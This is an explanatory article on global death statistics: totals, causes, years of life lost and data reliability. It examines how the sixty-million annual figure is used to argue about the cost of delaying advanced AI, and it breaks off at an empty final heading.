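# How many of the world's sixty million yearly deaths could advanced AI avert?

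## What is the sixty million figure, and how does it enter arguments about AI?

About sixty million of the world's little over eight billion people die each year. This figure is an estimate, because many countries do not register every death. Statisticians combine death certificates with censuses and household surveys, and use models to fill in missing data. Most writers take their totals from one of three bodies: the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which runs the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD); the World Health Organization (WHO); and the Population Division of the United Nations.

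The total also appears in arguments about how fast to develop artificial intelligence. Some writers expect advanced AI to bring cures for most of what kills people. Advanced AI here means AI that can do most of the intellectual work of biomedical research at least as well as human experts. If these writers are right, slowing its development would lead to deaths that could have been avoided, and some of them put the number at or near the whole sixty million a year. This loss is called delay cost, which is the number of deaths, or years of life lost, because a beneficial technology arrives later than it could have.

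### The totals

The latest GBD round covers 2023. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) gives 60.0 million deaths for that year, with a 95 per cent uncertainty interval of 59.0 to 61.2 million. A companion paper, *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (Schumacher, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), gives 60.1 million. WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026) gives 61 million for the same year. The UN figure for 2025 is 63 million, according to *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), which Our World in Data keeps up to date.

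| Source | Year | Deaths in the year | Per month | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBD (Causes of Death Collaborators) | 2023 | 60.0 million | 5.0 million | 165,000 |
| WHO | 2023 | 61 million | 5.1 million | 167,000 |
| UN (in Ritchie and Mathieu) | 2025 | 63 million | 5.3 million | 173,000 |

WHO's total lies inside the GBD interval, so the two are broadly consistent. The UN figure is a projection for a later year from *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), which gives estimates through 2023 and projections after that. That revision is still current. INED's *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute based on the same revision, lists 8.3 billion people and 7.7 deaths per thousand, or about 64 million deaths a year.

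Some of the remaining difference comes from method. In countries without reliable registration, surveys give a fair idea of how many children die, because interviewers can ask mothers about each birth. Deaths at 60 or 70 are much harder to measure this way. Demographers traditionally fill the gap with a model life table, which shows how death rates at different ages are related in populations that keep good records. The UN still does this. Schumacher and colleagues abandoned the tables for the 2023 GBD round and fitted a single statistical model to the age-specific data, partly because old-age death rates in sub-Saharan Africa are lower than the tables imply. Their estimates for people of 50 and over in that region were 13 per cent lower than those of the previous round, and their estimates for ages 5 to 14 were 87 per cent higher.

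The choice of year can matter more than the choice of source. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* reports figures from an earlier GBD round: 57.0 million deaths in 2019, 63.1 million in 2020 and 67.9 million in 2021, when COVID-19 was at its worst. Treating 2021 as a typical year overstates yearly deaths by several million.

### Why the yearly number is rising

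The number of deaths in a year (D) is the number of people at each age (Nₐ) multiplied by the death rate at that age (mₐ), summed over all ages, or D = Σ Nₐ × mₐ. The total can therefore rise while the death rate at every age falls, which is roughly what has happened over the long run. Schumacher and colleagues estimate that yearly deaths rose by 35 per cent between 1950 and 2023, while the age-standardised death rate fell by 67 per cent.

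An age-standardised death rate is adjusted so that populations with different age structures can be compared. In INED's table, Africa has 7.5 deaths a year per thousand people and Europe has 11.4, even though life expectancy is 64 years in Africa and 80 in Europe. Europe's rate is higher because 21 per cent of Europeans are 65 or over, against 4 per cent of Africans. To remove this effect, statisticians apply each region's death rate at each age to one fixed population. On this basis, Schumacher and colleagues arrive at 1,133 deaths per 100,000 for sub-Saharan Africa and 443 for the high-income countries.

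Population growth and ageing have both raised the number of yearly deaths, while falling death rates at most ages have limited the increase. By 2017, ageing alone was adding 12 million deaths a year compared with 1990, according to *Population ageing and mortality during 1990–2017*.

Ageing will keep raising the number of yearly deaths for decades. The US Census Bureau's *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (2026) reports that people aged 65 and over outnumber those aged 5 and under for the first time on record. The United Nations projects that by the late 2050s more than half of all deaths will come at age 80 or later, compared with 17 per cent in 1995. Ritchie and Mathieu explain that yearly deaths will keep rising until they match yearly births, when the world's population will stop growing. The UN expects this to happen in the mid-2080s. Births should stay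 near 135 million a year for the next two decades and then decline slowly, so yearly deaths should be far above today's 63 million when they match births.

If the harm of delay is measured in raw deaths, a year's delay in the 2050s would therefore appear worse than a year's delay now, even if people of every age were healthier by then. Much of the increase in deaths would come from people dying at 85 who in an earlier generation would have died at 60.

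### How writers on AI use the figure

The boldest version comes from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who wrote that AI will make people immortal and so "every month we delay its progress costs 5 million lives". Five million is the total number of deaths worldwide each month. Calum Chace reports in *Pedro Domingos* that Domingos also firmly opposes the six-month moratorium on AI development called for by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with technological risk. At five million a month, a six-month pause would mean thirty million deaths.

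Peter Clarke, a journalist, quotes the claim in *Merion West* and argues that if life is worth sustaining, it is wrong to delay a technology that sustains it. Clarke is more careful about the number than Domingos, writing that many of these deaths, though not all, come from age-related illness, and that AI could "potentially" prevent the ones that do.

In *The costs of caution* (2023), Kelsey Piper writes that about 150,000 people die each day, and that sufficiently advanced medical technology could in some sense prevent nearly all of these deaths. Piper imagines going from tens of thousands of top human researchers to hundreds of millions of AI researchers, and argues that someone who expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should then see a good chance of one within years. Piper still argues for going slower, because she thinks the risk of a catastrophe with no recovery is too high, but she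 wants advocates of caution to admit the harm that caution could do.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares a future without superintelligence, in which 170,000 people die every day "of disease, aging, and other tragedies", with one in which superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths but brings new risks from AI itself. He concludes that people now alive should often accept a high risk of disaster to reach superintelligence reasonably soon. Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, identifies the daily death toll as part of the reason for that conclusion.

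Piper's daily figure comes to 55 million deaths a year, Domingos's monthly one to 60 million and Bostrom's to 62 million. Piper's is a little low and the other two are about right. Swapping one total for another wouldn't change any of these arguments much, because they depend on how many of the deaths an earlier arrival of AI would prevent. Estimates of that number could be wrong by far more than a few million.

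### From a total to an avertable share

An avertable death is a death that would not have happened in the year it did if a stated treatment or measure had been in use. Anyone counting avertable deaths must therefore say what would have prevented them. Using the sixty million figure to estimate the harm from delaying AI requires establishing four things: whether a treatment is possible, whether it would reach the people who would otherwise die, whether AI would make it available sooner, and how long the people it saves would then live.

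In an invented example, a disease kills a million people a year. A new drug would prevent 60 per cent of the deaths among patients who take it, and half of all patients would get it, so it would prevent 300,000 deaths a year. A year's delay in AI would delay the drug by only six months, because clinical trials determine much of the timetable. The delay would therefore lead to 150,000 additional deaths, not the million found by counting every death from the disease. If those 150,000 patients would have lived another four years on average before dying of something else, the delay would lead to the loss of 600,000 years of life.

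Domingos's claim assumes the highest possible value for each of these quantities. It assumes that AI can prevent any death, that the remedy reaches everyone at once, that each month lost in AI is a month lost in medicine, and that those saved never die. Some of these assumptions may turn out to be nearly true of a sufficiently powerful technology. But each depends on separate evidence, and because the quantities are multiplied together, moderate doubts about several of them greatly reduce the estimate.

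Clarke writes that the toilet has saved over a billion lives, and that impeding it would have led to as many untimely deaths. That may be true, but the example shows how easy it is to overlook whether an invention reaches the people who need it. The toilet is very old, yet WHO still attributes 1.4 million deaths in 2019 to inadequate water, sanitation and hygiene.

#### What a cause of death is

Sorting deaths by whether a treatment could prevent them begins with tables of causes. These normally list each death under one underlying cause, the disease or injury that began the chain of events leading to it. For example, if an old woman falls and breaks her hip, develops pneumonia in hospital because she cannot move about, and dies of the pneumonia, her death is counted under falls.

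Each death has exactly one underlying cause, so deaths by cause add up to the total. But the start of the chain of events leading to a death may not be the best place to intervene. A better antibiotic, a drug against bone loss or a handrail on the stairs might have saved this woman, and the entry "falls" doesn't distinguish between them. WHO estimates that only about a third of deaths in 2023 were reported with a cause, so modellers estimated the rest of the causes in the table.

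Researchers also count deaths by risk, to estimate what prevention could do. Risk-attributable deaths are those that would not have occurred if exposure to a risk, such as smoking, had been at its safest level. WHO's figure of 6.6 million deaths from air pollution in 2021 is a count of risk-attributable deaths. Adding it to the deaths by cause would count the same people twice, because they are already included under headings such as heart disease, stroke and lung disease.

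Deaths attributed to different risks also can't be added together. In a hypothetical set of 100 fatal heart attacks, 40 would not have happened if nobody smoked, and 50 would not have happened if everyone's blood pressure had been at the safest level. Twenty deaths are in both groups because either change would have prevented them. The two risks together account for 70 deaths, although the separate figures sum to 90. Adding that 90 to the 100 deaths from heart disease would count the same deaths again and give a total of 190 for 100 people.

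#### How much life a death costs

A count of deaths gives the same weight to a two-year-old who dies of malaria and a ninety-year-old who dies of heart failure. Years of life lost instead weights each death by the number of years a person of that age could still have expected to live. GBD bases this life expectancy on the lowest death rate that any country has achieved at each age. If a two-year-old could expect another 86 years and an 85-year-old another 7, one death at two would count about as much as twelve deaths at 85.

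Yearly deaths and years of life lost can move in opposite directions. Between 2000 and 2023 yearly deaths rose by 18 per cent, from 50.7 to 60.0 million, but the Causes of Death Collaborators found that years of life lost fell by 12 per cent, from 2.06 to 1.81 billion, as deaths among the young became rarer. The 2023 total is still about 30 years lost per death on average.

A cure would give the average patient less than thirty years, however, because the standard assumes that a person saved goes on to face the lowest death rates in the world. A real patient saved from cancer at 80 may already have a failing heart. Demographers call the other causes of death to which such a patient remains exposed competing risks. A treatment for ageing itself could add far more than thirty years. Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which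 gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Averting the same sixty million deaths could therefore add four years of life per death averted, or thirty, or more than a thousand, depending on what the treatment does.

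## What do people die of, at what age and where?

Noncommunicable diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and dementia, killed 44.8 million of the 60.0 million people who died in 2023, or about three quarters. Another 10.3 million died of what GBD calls communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional diseases, meaning infections, complications of pregnancy and birth, and malnutrition. Injuries, including those from suicide and war, killed the other 4.9 million.

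GBD splits these three groups into 22 clusters and the clusters into 292 causes, and *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* gives a death count for each. Merging some of the clusters leaves twelve blocks. Every death belongs to exactly one block, so the blocks add up to the world total, apart from rounding.

| Cause of death, 2023 | Deaths (millions) | Share of deaths | Years of life lost (millions) | Share of years lost | Years lost per death |
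|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease | 19.16 | 31.9% | 396 | 21.9% | 21 |
| Cancers and other tumours | 10.57 | 17.6% | 267 | 14.8% | 25 |
| Infections | 8.17 | 13.6% | 379 | 21.0% | 46 |
| Chronic respiratory disease | 4.16 | 6.9% | 79 | 4.4% | 19 |
| Diabetes and kidney disease | 3.54 | 5.9% | 82 | 4.5% | 23 |
| Unintentional injuries, including transport | 3.50 | 5.8% | 152 | 8.4% | 43 |
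| Dementia and other neurological disease | 3.02 | 5.0% | 48 | 2.6% | 16 |
| Digestive disease | 2.42 | 4.0% | 70 | 3.9% | 29 |
| Other noncommunicable disease | 1.98 | 3.3% | 93 | 5.2% | 47 |
| Maternal and neonatal causes | 1.87 | 3.1% | 161 | 8.9% | 86 |
| Suicide and violence | 1.37 | 2.3% | 69 | 3.8% | 50 |
| Nutritional deficiencies | 0.29 | 0.5% | 13 | 0.7% | 45 |
| **All causes** | **60.04** | **100%** | **1,809** | **100%** | **30** |

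### The largest causes

Two diseases cause most cardiovascular deaths. Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart muscle's blood supply, killed 8.9 million people, and stroke killed 6.8 million. Together they account for 26 per cent of all deaths, about one and a half times as many as cancer. Slightly under half of the stroke deaths came from a blocked artery and the rest from bleeding in or around the brain. Our World in Data's *Causes of Death* charts the same GBD figures and puts "heart diseases" at 32 per cent of deaths, but that share includes stroke and would be about 21 per cent without it.

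Cancer deaths are spread over many more diseases. Lung cancer killed 2.0 million people, cancer of the colon and rectum 1.1 million, stomach cancer 0.94 million and breast cancer 0.78 million. Cancers of the oesophagus, pancreas and liver each killed between 0.5 and 0.6 million. Curing cancer would therefore probably take a series of treatments, and even a perfect treatment for lung cancer, which kills the most people, would avert only about 3 per cent of the world's deaths.

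Most deaths from chronic respiratory disease (3.4 million) were due to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting obstruction of the airways. Diabetes killed 2.0 million people and chronic kidney disease 1.5 million. Cirrhosis and other chronic liver diseases killed 1.3 million, over half of all deaths from digestive disease. Dementia killed 2.2 million, with an uncertainty interval of 0.5 to 5.4 million, far wider than for any other cause of similar size.

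Among injuries, road crashes killed 1.3 million people, falls 860,000 and drowning 290,000. Suicide killed 767,000, more than homicide (436,000) and armed conflict and terrorism (159,000) combined. A few of these counts vary widely from year to year. Natural disasters killed 89,000 people in 2023, when a large earthquake struck Türkiye, but 9,000 in 2000.

In the block of other noncommunicable diseases, birth defects killed 563,000 people, mostly very young children, which is why the block has so many years of life lost per death. Urinary diseases killed 396,000 people, and alcohol and drug use disorders killed about 172,000 each.

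### Infections

Pneumonia and other infections of the lower airways kill more people than any other kind of infection. Their death toll has hardly changed since 2000, while deaths from most other major infections have fallen by a quarter or more.

| Infection | Deaths in 2000 (thousands) | Deaths in 2023 (thousands) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower respiratory infections | 2,647 | 2,501 | −5% |
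| Diarrhoeal diseases | 2,336 | 1,107 | −53% |
| Tuberculosis (in people without HIV) | 1,760 | 1,011 | −43% |
| HIV/AIDS | 1,489 | 833 | −44% |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 798 | n/a |
| Malaria | 881 | 670 | −24% |
| Meningitis | 429 | 259 | −40% |
| Measles | 763 | 144 | −81% |
| Whooping cough | 206 | 115 | −44% |
| Acute viral hepatitis | 172 | 93 | −46% |
| Typhoid and paratyphoid | 231 | 83 | −64% |
| All other infections | 708 | 556 | −21% |
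| **All infections** | **11,622** | **8,170** | **−30%** |

COVID-19 killed 9.4 million people in 2021 and was that year's leading cause of death after adjustment for age. By 2023 it ranked twentieth. Without it, deaths from infections would have fallen by 37 per cent since 2000.

GBD assigns each death one underlying cause, which affects the totals for some of these diseases. When someone with HIV dies of tuberculosis, GBD counts the death under HIV. About 210,000 people died this way in 2023, so tuberculosis played a part in 1.2 million deaths rather than 1.0 million. Nine in ten of the people counted under tuberculosis had a strain that standard drugs can treat.

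The same rule places many deaths that began with an infection outside the infection block. Hepatitis B and C together led to 1.1 million deaths, but only 53,000 of these appear under infections. The rest appear under cirrhosis and liver cancer, because the viruses usually kill by damaging the liver over decades. Our World in Data also lists cervical cancer, which killed 370,000 women, as a cancer to which infections contribute. GBD counts sepsis in newborns under neonatal causes, and skin and urinary tract infections under noncommunicable disease. Together, these deaths outside the infection block total about two million. A new vaccine or antibiotic could therefore reduce deaths in several rows of the first table, and an estimate based on the infection row alone would understate its benefit.

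### How the picture changes when years of life are counted

Communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional diseases cause 17 per cent of deaths but 31 per cent of years of life lost, or 553 million years out of 1,809 million. Injuries cause 8 per cent of deaths and 12 per cent of years lost. Noncommunicable diseases cause 75 per cent of deaths but 57 per cent of years lost, because they mostly kill people who had fewer years left.

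Counting years of life lost instead of deaths makes the most difference for newborns. A baby who dies of a neonatal disorder loses about 90 years by GBD's standard, while a person who dies of a neurological disease loses 16 on average. Preterm birth killed 623,000 babies in 2023, less than a third of the number of people lung cancer killed, but it accounted for more years of life lost, 56 million against 46 million.

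Whether we count deaths or years of life lost matters for arguments about delay. Cardiovascular disease and cancer together cause half of all deaths, but only 37 per cent of the years of life lost. Ending deaths from neurological disease would avert 3.0 million deaths a year. Ending maternal and neonatal deaths would avert 1.9 million, but would save more than three times as many years of life.

Ninety years is generous, because most of the babies who die are born in places where the risks are much higher than GBD's standard assumes. But the ranking doesn't depend on that figure. If each of the 1.63 million babies who died of neonatal disorders had lost only 64 years, which is life expectancy in Africa, the total would still be 104 million years, more than twice the total for neurological disease under GBD's standard.

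Ischaemic heart disease caused the most years of life lost in 2023, with a total of 183 million, followed by neonatal disorders with 146 million and stroke with 140 million. Neonatal disorders are often described as the leading cause, and *Global burden of 292 causes of death* ranks them first, using rates adjusted to a fixed age structure.

### Age at death in different regions

The average age at death rose from 46.8 years in 1990 to 63.4 in 2023, according to *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*. It differs greatly between regions.

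| Mean age at death, 2023 | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| World | 61.2 | 65.9 |
| High-income countries | 74.8 | 80.9 |
| Japan (highest of any country) | 79.8 | 86.0 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 35.6 | 38.0 |
| Western sub-Saharan Africa | 31.9 | 33.2 |
| Niger (lowest of any country) | 21.8 | 21.5 |

These figures are mean ages at death, not life expectancies. The mean of 36 for men in sub-Saharan Africa does not imply that a typical man there dies at that age. It is low partly because death rates are high, especially among small children, and partly because the region has many children and few old people.

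Differences in age structure can give two countries very different mean ages at death, even if children and old people are as safe in one as in the other. In a made-up example, one child in 100 and five old people in 100 die each year in both countries, the children at age 2 and the old people at age 80. The first country has 900 children and 100 old people, so nine children and five old people die, and the mean age at death is about 30. The second has 200 children and 800 old people, so two children and 40 old people die, and the mean is about 76.

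To separate the effect of a population's age from the effect of its death rates, GBD also calculates an expected mean age at death, which is the mean a country would have if its people died at the world's average rate for their age and sex. Swiss women who die of ischaemic heart disease are 88.4 years old on average, against an expected 81.6. In South Sudan the average is 61.2, against an expected 68.5. About 13 of the 27 years between the two countries reflect the ages of the women living there, and about 14 reflect differences in their risk of dying at a given age.

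The same pattern holds for other diseases often associated with old age. Women who die of lung cancer are on average 82.8 years old in Japan and 55.6 in Malawi, almost 13 years younger than expected from Malawi's age structure. For chronic kidney disease, the averages are 89.4 in Spain and 46.1 in Angola. A treatment that kept these patients alive would usually add more years of life in Malawi or Angola than in Japan or Spain, if it reached them and they did not soon die of something else.

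Causes of death also differ by place. In western, eastern and central sub-Saharan Africa, communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional diseases caused 51 per cent of deaths in 2023, three times the world share but down from 73 per cent in 1990. Many of those who die are small children. Our World in Data puts deaths under the age of five at about five million worldwide in 2019, including 2.2 million from infections and 1.9 million from preterm birth and other disorders around birth.

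Noncommunicable diseases are a problem in poor countries as well as rich ones. They make up a larger share of deaths in rich countries because fewer people there die of something else first. Our World in Data finds that, among people of the same age, countries with high death rates from communicable diseases tend to have high death rates from noncommunicable diseases too.

The risk is also growing in some poor regions. Between 2000 and 2023, the chance that a woman in sub-Saharan Africa would die of ischaemic heart disease before the age of 70 rose by 81 per cent, and her chance of dying of breast cancer by that age more than tripled. Part of such an increase can come from fewer deaths from other causes, since a woman who does not die of AIDS at 30 may live long enough to develop heart disease. But age-standardised death rates from cardiovascular disease and cancer have also risen in the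 region, so longer survival can't be the whole explanation.

### Changes since 2000

The world had 9.3 million more deaths in 2023 than in 2000. Deaths from communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional diseases fell by 4.7 million, while deaths from noncommunicable diseases rose by 13.7 million and deaths from injuries by 0.3 million.

Deaths from noncommunicable disease rose mostly because the population grew and aged. The age-standardised death rate from these diseases fell by 24 per cent. The rate for cardiovascular disease fell by 33 per cent while the number of deaths rose by 31 per cent, and the rate for cancer fell by 19 per cent while deaths rose by 49 per cent. Medicine and prevention have made considerable progress against these two largest causes of death, but more people now die of them.

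Progress against some other diseases has been much weaker. Deaths from dementia rose by 136 per cent, and the age-standardised rate has hardly changed. Deaths from diabetes more than doubled, and the rate probably rose too. Drug use disorders, which GBD classes as noncommunicable, kill twice as many people as in 2000. They are the main reason the death rate from noncommunicable disease among men aged 25 to 29 more than doubled in high-income North America.

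As deaths have shifted towards older people, the average number of years of life lost per death has fallen from 41 in 2000 to 30 in 2023. This fall will probably continue, since the United Nations (2024) expects people aged 80 and over to outnumber infants by the mid-2030s and most deaths to occur at 80 or later by the late 2050s. Averting a typical death would then save fewer years than it does today, unless the treatment also slowed ageing.

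## How reliable are the figures where few deaths are medically certified?

According to WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026*, countries reported a cause to WHO for about 21 million of the estimated 61 million deaths in 2023. About 15 million of these had a detailed code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list of causes. Some of those codes are too vague to use, which leaves 12 million deaths with a usable code, a fifth of the world total.

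Those 12 million are not a random sample. WHO found that by the end of 2025 nearly a third of countries had never reported causes of death, and about half had either no data or data of low or very low quality. Only 18 per cent of countries were reporting deaths within a year. Registering a death is also easier than finding out its cause. In southeast Asia, authorities registered 69 per cent of deaths in 2020, but doctors certified a cause for only 17 per cent, according to WHO figures cited in *Causes of death in rural southeast Asia by electronic verbal autopsy* (Htun, Phommasone and colleagues, 2025).

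WHO also uses models to estimate missing causes of death. But in May 2026 it still listed its "Global health estimates 2023" as forthcoming, so GBD was the main source of worldwide figures by cause for 2023.

### How GBD fills the gaps

The 2023 round of GBD drew on 55,761 sources, including death registers, surveys, cancer registries and police records. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* describes how researchers turn these into death counts. They leave out a register if it covers less than half the deaths in its area in a given year, or if more than half of its entries have seriously defective codes. These rules removed 283 sets of records, each covering one country for one year.

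GBD researchers call the defective entries garbage codes. Some are too vague, some are implausible, and some name a late stage of an illness, such as heart failure, instead of the disease that caused it. The researchers redistribute these deaths among the diseases that could have led to them. They then correct for unregistered deaths by multiplying each cause's share of the recorded deaths by the estimated total deaths for the same age group, sex, place and year.

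Suppose that 10,000 men in their early sixties die in a country in one year, and that the country registers 6,000 of the deaths. The register lists 1,200 under ischaemic heart disease and 1,200 under heart failure, and researchers judge that a third of the heart failure deaths began as ischaemic heart disease. That makes 1,600 of the 6,000 registered deaths, or 27 per cent, so the estimate for all 10,000 men is about 2,700. This assumes that the unregistered men died of the same causes in the same proportions. If they were mostly poor villagers, and only 15 per cent of them died of ischaemic heart disease, the true number would be 2,200 and the estimate would be over a fifth too high.

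Many countries still have no usable data for many years. For 214 of the 292 causes, GBD fills these gaps with the Cause of Death Ensemble model. It fits many statistical models, each of which predicts a disease's death rate from a different set of covariates, meaning facts about a population that tend to go with the disease. It then tests each model on data not used to fit it, and combines the results. For a country without data, the estimate comes from its covariates and from patterns in neighbouring countries. The tests measure the models' accuracy in places that keep records, which may be a poor guide to their accuracy in places that don't.

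GBD models each disease separately, so the results would not add up to the number of people who died. It therefore scales them to the all-cause total. If the models gave 11,000 deaths for a group in which 10,000 people died, the estimate for every cause would be cut by about 9 per cent. This stops the same death from being counted under two causes, but it also spreads errors, because an overestimate for dementia lowers the estimate for heart disease.

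Even countries with good registers send their data late. GBD had registration data from 83 countries and territories for 2020 but from only 38 for 2022, so its figures for 2023 depend more on modelling than those for earlier years.

### Asking the family

Where people die at home without a doctor, researchers can use verbal autopsy. A fieldworker asks a relative or carer about the symptoms and events before the death, and a doctor or a computer program infers the cause from the answers. In *Physician assignment of causes of death from verbal autopsies*, Rao, Kalter and colleagues (2026) estimate that a doctor takes about 15 minutes to review each death. Software needs no doctor and treats every record the same way, but they recommend that doctors still review at least a sample. They call verbal autopsy "at best an interim arrangement" until doctors certify every death. Aid cuts have disrupted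 public health surveillance in 45 of 108 low- and middle-income countries, which probably means fewer verbal autopsy interviews.

Htun and colleagues used the method in 510 villages in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Thailand. Between 2021 and 2024 they obtained interviews for 3,413 of 3,733 reported deaths, and two doctors independently coded each interview. In Thailand 97 per cent of the dead had a death certificate, compared with 0.4 per cent in Laos. The share of deaths caused by noncommunicable diseases ranged from 54 per cent in Laos to 70 per cent in Cambodia. The team did not choose the villages at random, so these are not national figures. But they come from interviews about individual deaths, and they support GBD's finding that noncommunicable diseases are a major cause of death in poor places as well as rich ones.

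The same study reports deaths by broad group, such as cardiovascular disease, because verbal autopsy is less reliable for single diseases. Verbal autopsy is also less informative for deaths at 70 or over. This seriously weakens estimates of what new drugs could do, because many deaths from heart disease, cancer and dementia occur at those ages.

### Testing verbal autopsy against tissue samples

The best test compares the interview with physical evidence from the same person. Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues did this in *Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms* (2026) for 1,379 newborns and 1,080 older children under five who died at research sites in six African countries and Bangladesh. Staff took small tissue samples after death and tested them for infections, and a panel of specialists decided the cause of death from the samples,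 medical records and interview. The researchers compared the panel's decisions with those of three widely used programs that had only the interview. Because the panel also saw the interview, the programs' true error rates may be somewhat higher than the study found.

For newborns, the programs identified 62 to 85 per cent of the deaths that the panel attributed to preterm birth, but only 12 to 22 per cent of those from sepsis, meningitis and similar infections. They assigned 31 to 44 per cent of these infection deaths to preterm birth. One reason is that a baby can be both premature and infected. One program checks causes in a fixed order, with sepsis near the end, and stops at the first that fits. Of 61 newborns whose deaths the panel attributed to infection, 37 met that program's criteria for sepsis, but it assigned sepsis to only two of them.

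Researchers who know a program's error rates can use them to calculate the true share of deaths from each cause. In an invented district, 500 newborns die of infection and 500 of preterm birth. A program classifies 40 per cent of the infection deaths correctly and attributes the rest to preterm birth. It also attributes 10 per cent of the preterm deaths to infection. It therefore attributes 200 + 50 = 250 deaths to infection, a quarter of the total, when the true share is half.

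Let p be the true share of deaths due to infection, a the chance that the program labels an infection death correctly, and b the chance that it labels a preterm death as an infection. The apparent share is q = a × p + b × (1 − p), so p = (q − b) / (a − b). Here that is (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.5. With more causes, the same method uses a full table of error rates.

The estimated true share depends heavily on the error rates. If the program recognised 50 per cent of infection deaths instead of 40, the same apparent share of 25 per cent would mean a true share of 37.5 per cent. If a and b were equal, the program's answers would contain no information about the true share.

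Error rates also differ between countries. The share of newborn infections that one program recognised ranged from 6 per cent in South Africa to 31 per cent in Kenya. Pramanik and colleagues therefore estimated separate rates for each country and applied Mozambique's to 1,192 newborn deaths from that country's national survey. With the three programs combined, the correction raised the share of deaths attributed to infection from 26 to 58 per cent (uncertainty interval 47 to 68 per cent). The share attributed to preterm birth fell from 29 to 12 per cent, and the share attributed to complications during birth fell from 25 to 13 per cent. Among older children, the correction raised malaria's share and lowered pneumonia's.

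The correction assumes that the programs make the same mistakes across Mozambique as at the research sites. Nobody can check this without taking tissue samples elsewhere in the country. This programme has no comparable error rates for adults yet, because it collects samples only from stillbirths and children under five.

### When official records are wrong

A country can register most deaths and still have poor data on their causes. South Africa registers over 90 per cent of deaths above the age of two, but the doctors who certify them often lack the patient's full history, and a village headman's sworn statement replaces the medical certificate for some deaths. Maqungo, Nannan and colleagues (2024), in *Can verbal autopsies be used on a national scale?*, compared the official causes with verbal autopsies from 27 randomly chosen sub-districts, home to about a tenth of the population.

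Privacy law barred officials from passing on families' details, so the team recruited through funeral firms and government offices. The team approached 9,730 families and interviewed 5,375 (55 per cent), covering only 15 per cent of the 36,976 deaths registered during the study period. Two doctors read each interview and chose the same cause in 57 per cent of cases. In most of the others, they agreed after discussion or referred the case to a panel.

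The doctors attributed 22.3 per cent of deaths to HIV/AIDS and a computer program attributed 18.5 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent in the official statistics. For tuberculosis, the doctors' figure and the official one were almost the same, at 6.9 and 6.7 per cent. The families interviewed may not be typical, and Maqungo and colleagues left the comparison with each patient's medical records to a later phase. But sampling is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap, and South Africa's own burden-of-disease estimates also support the higher figure. Some of the world's 12 million "meaningful" codes are therefore probably wrong, because a certificate that gives pneumonia as the cause has a meaningful code even if the patient had AIDS.

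### How far the estimates disagree

GBD's own revisions also indicate how large the errors can be. *Global burden of 288 causes of death and life expectancy decomposition* (Naghavi, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives the results of the round that ended in 2021. The round that ended in 2023 changed several of them considerably.

| Deaths (millions, with 95% uncertainty interval) | Round ending in 2021 | Round ending in 2023 |
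|---|---|---|
| All causes, 2019 | 57.0 (54.9–59.5) | 55.2 (54.8–55.5) |
| All causes, 2021 | 67.9 (65.0–70.8) | 65.9 (65.6–66.2) |
| COVID-19, 2020 | 4.8 (4.6–5.1) | 5.5 (5.2–5.7) |
| COVID-19, 2021 | 7.9 (7.5–8.4) | 9.4 (9.0–9.7) |

The totals changed by about 3 per cent, which matters little for arguments about AI. But the COVID-19 figure for 2021 rose by 19 per cent, and the old and new intervals don't overlap. The researchers changed their method between the rounds. In the earlier round, they used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic, and left 2.7 million pandemic-related deaths in 2021 in a separate category. In the newer round, they looked for COVID-19 deaths that doctors had recorded under other causes. GBD's intervals reflect uncertainty within a method, so they can be much too narrow if the method is wrong.

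GBD and WHO also disagree about the pandemic's death toll. WHO estimates 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, while GBD attributes 18.0 million deaths to COVID-19. Part of this gap arises because excess deaths include people who died of something else when health care broke down. The gap is proportionally much larger for 2023, when WHO estimates 3.3 million excess deaths and GBD attributes 0.8 million deaths to COVID-19. WHO thinks that by then most of the excess above officially reported deaths was COVID-19 that went unreported as testing declined. But an error of 1 per cent in the number of deaths WHO expected in a normal year would change its estimate of the excess by about 600,000.

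Malaria is difficult for a different reason. Its main symptom, fever, is common to many infections, so families often can't describe anything that sets it apart. In 2012 researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated far more malaria deaths than WHO did, mostly because they counted many more among people aged five and over. Estimates are still very uncertain. For sub-Saharan Africa in 2021, Naghavi and colleagues estimate 704,000 malaria deaths, with an interval from 265,000 to 1.4 million.

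Modelled figures can also mislead people who use them to study why deaths happen. For example, GBD's model of COVID-19 deaths could use a country's smoking, obesity and access to health care to predict its death rate. If a researcher using these estimates then finds that countries with worse health care had more COVID-19 deaths, part of that pattern may come from the model. The same problem can affect comparisons between rich and poor countries for any disease whose estimates depend on such predictors.

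*Global burden of 292 causes of death* acknowledges that its estimates are weaker where data are scarce, but argues that an estimate with a suitable uncertainty interval is better than no information. The GBD researchers also publish their code and rate the quality of each country's data from one to five stars. The paper's argument is a good defence of making estimates, because relying only on the 12 million well-coded deaths, which come mostly from countries with good records, would miss much of what kills people elsewhere. It is a weaker defence of using the estimates to rank diseases in a country with almost no data.

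### Which conclusions about avertable deaths hold up

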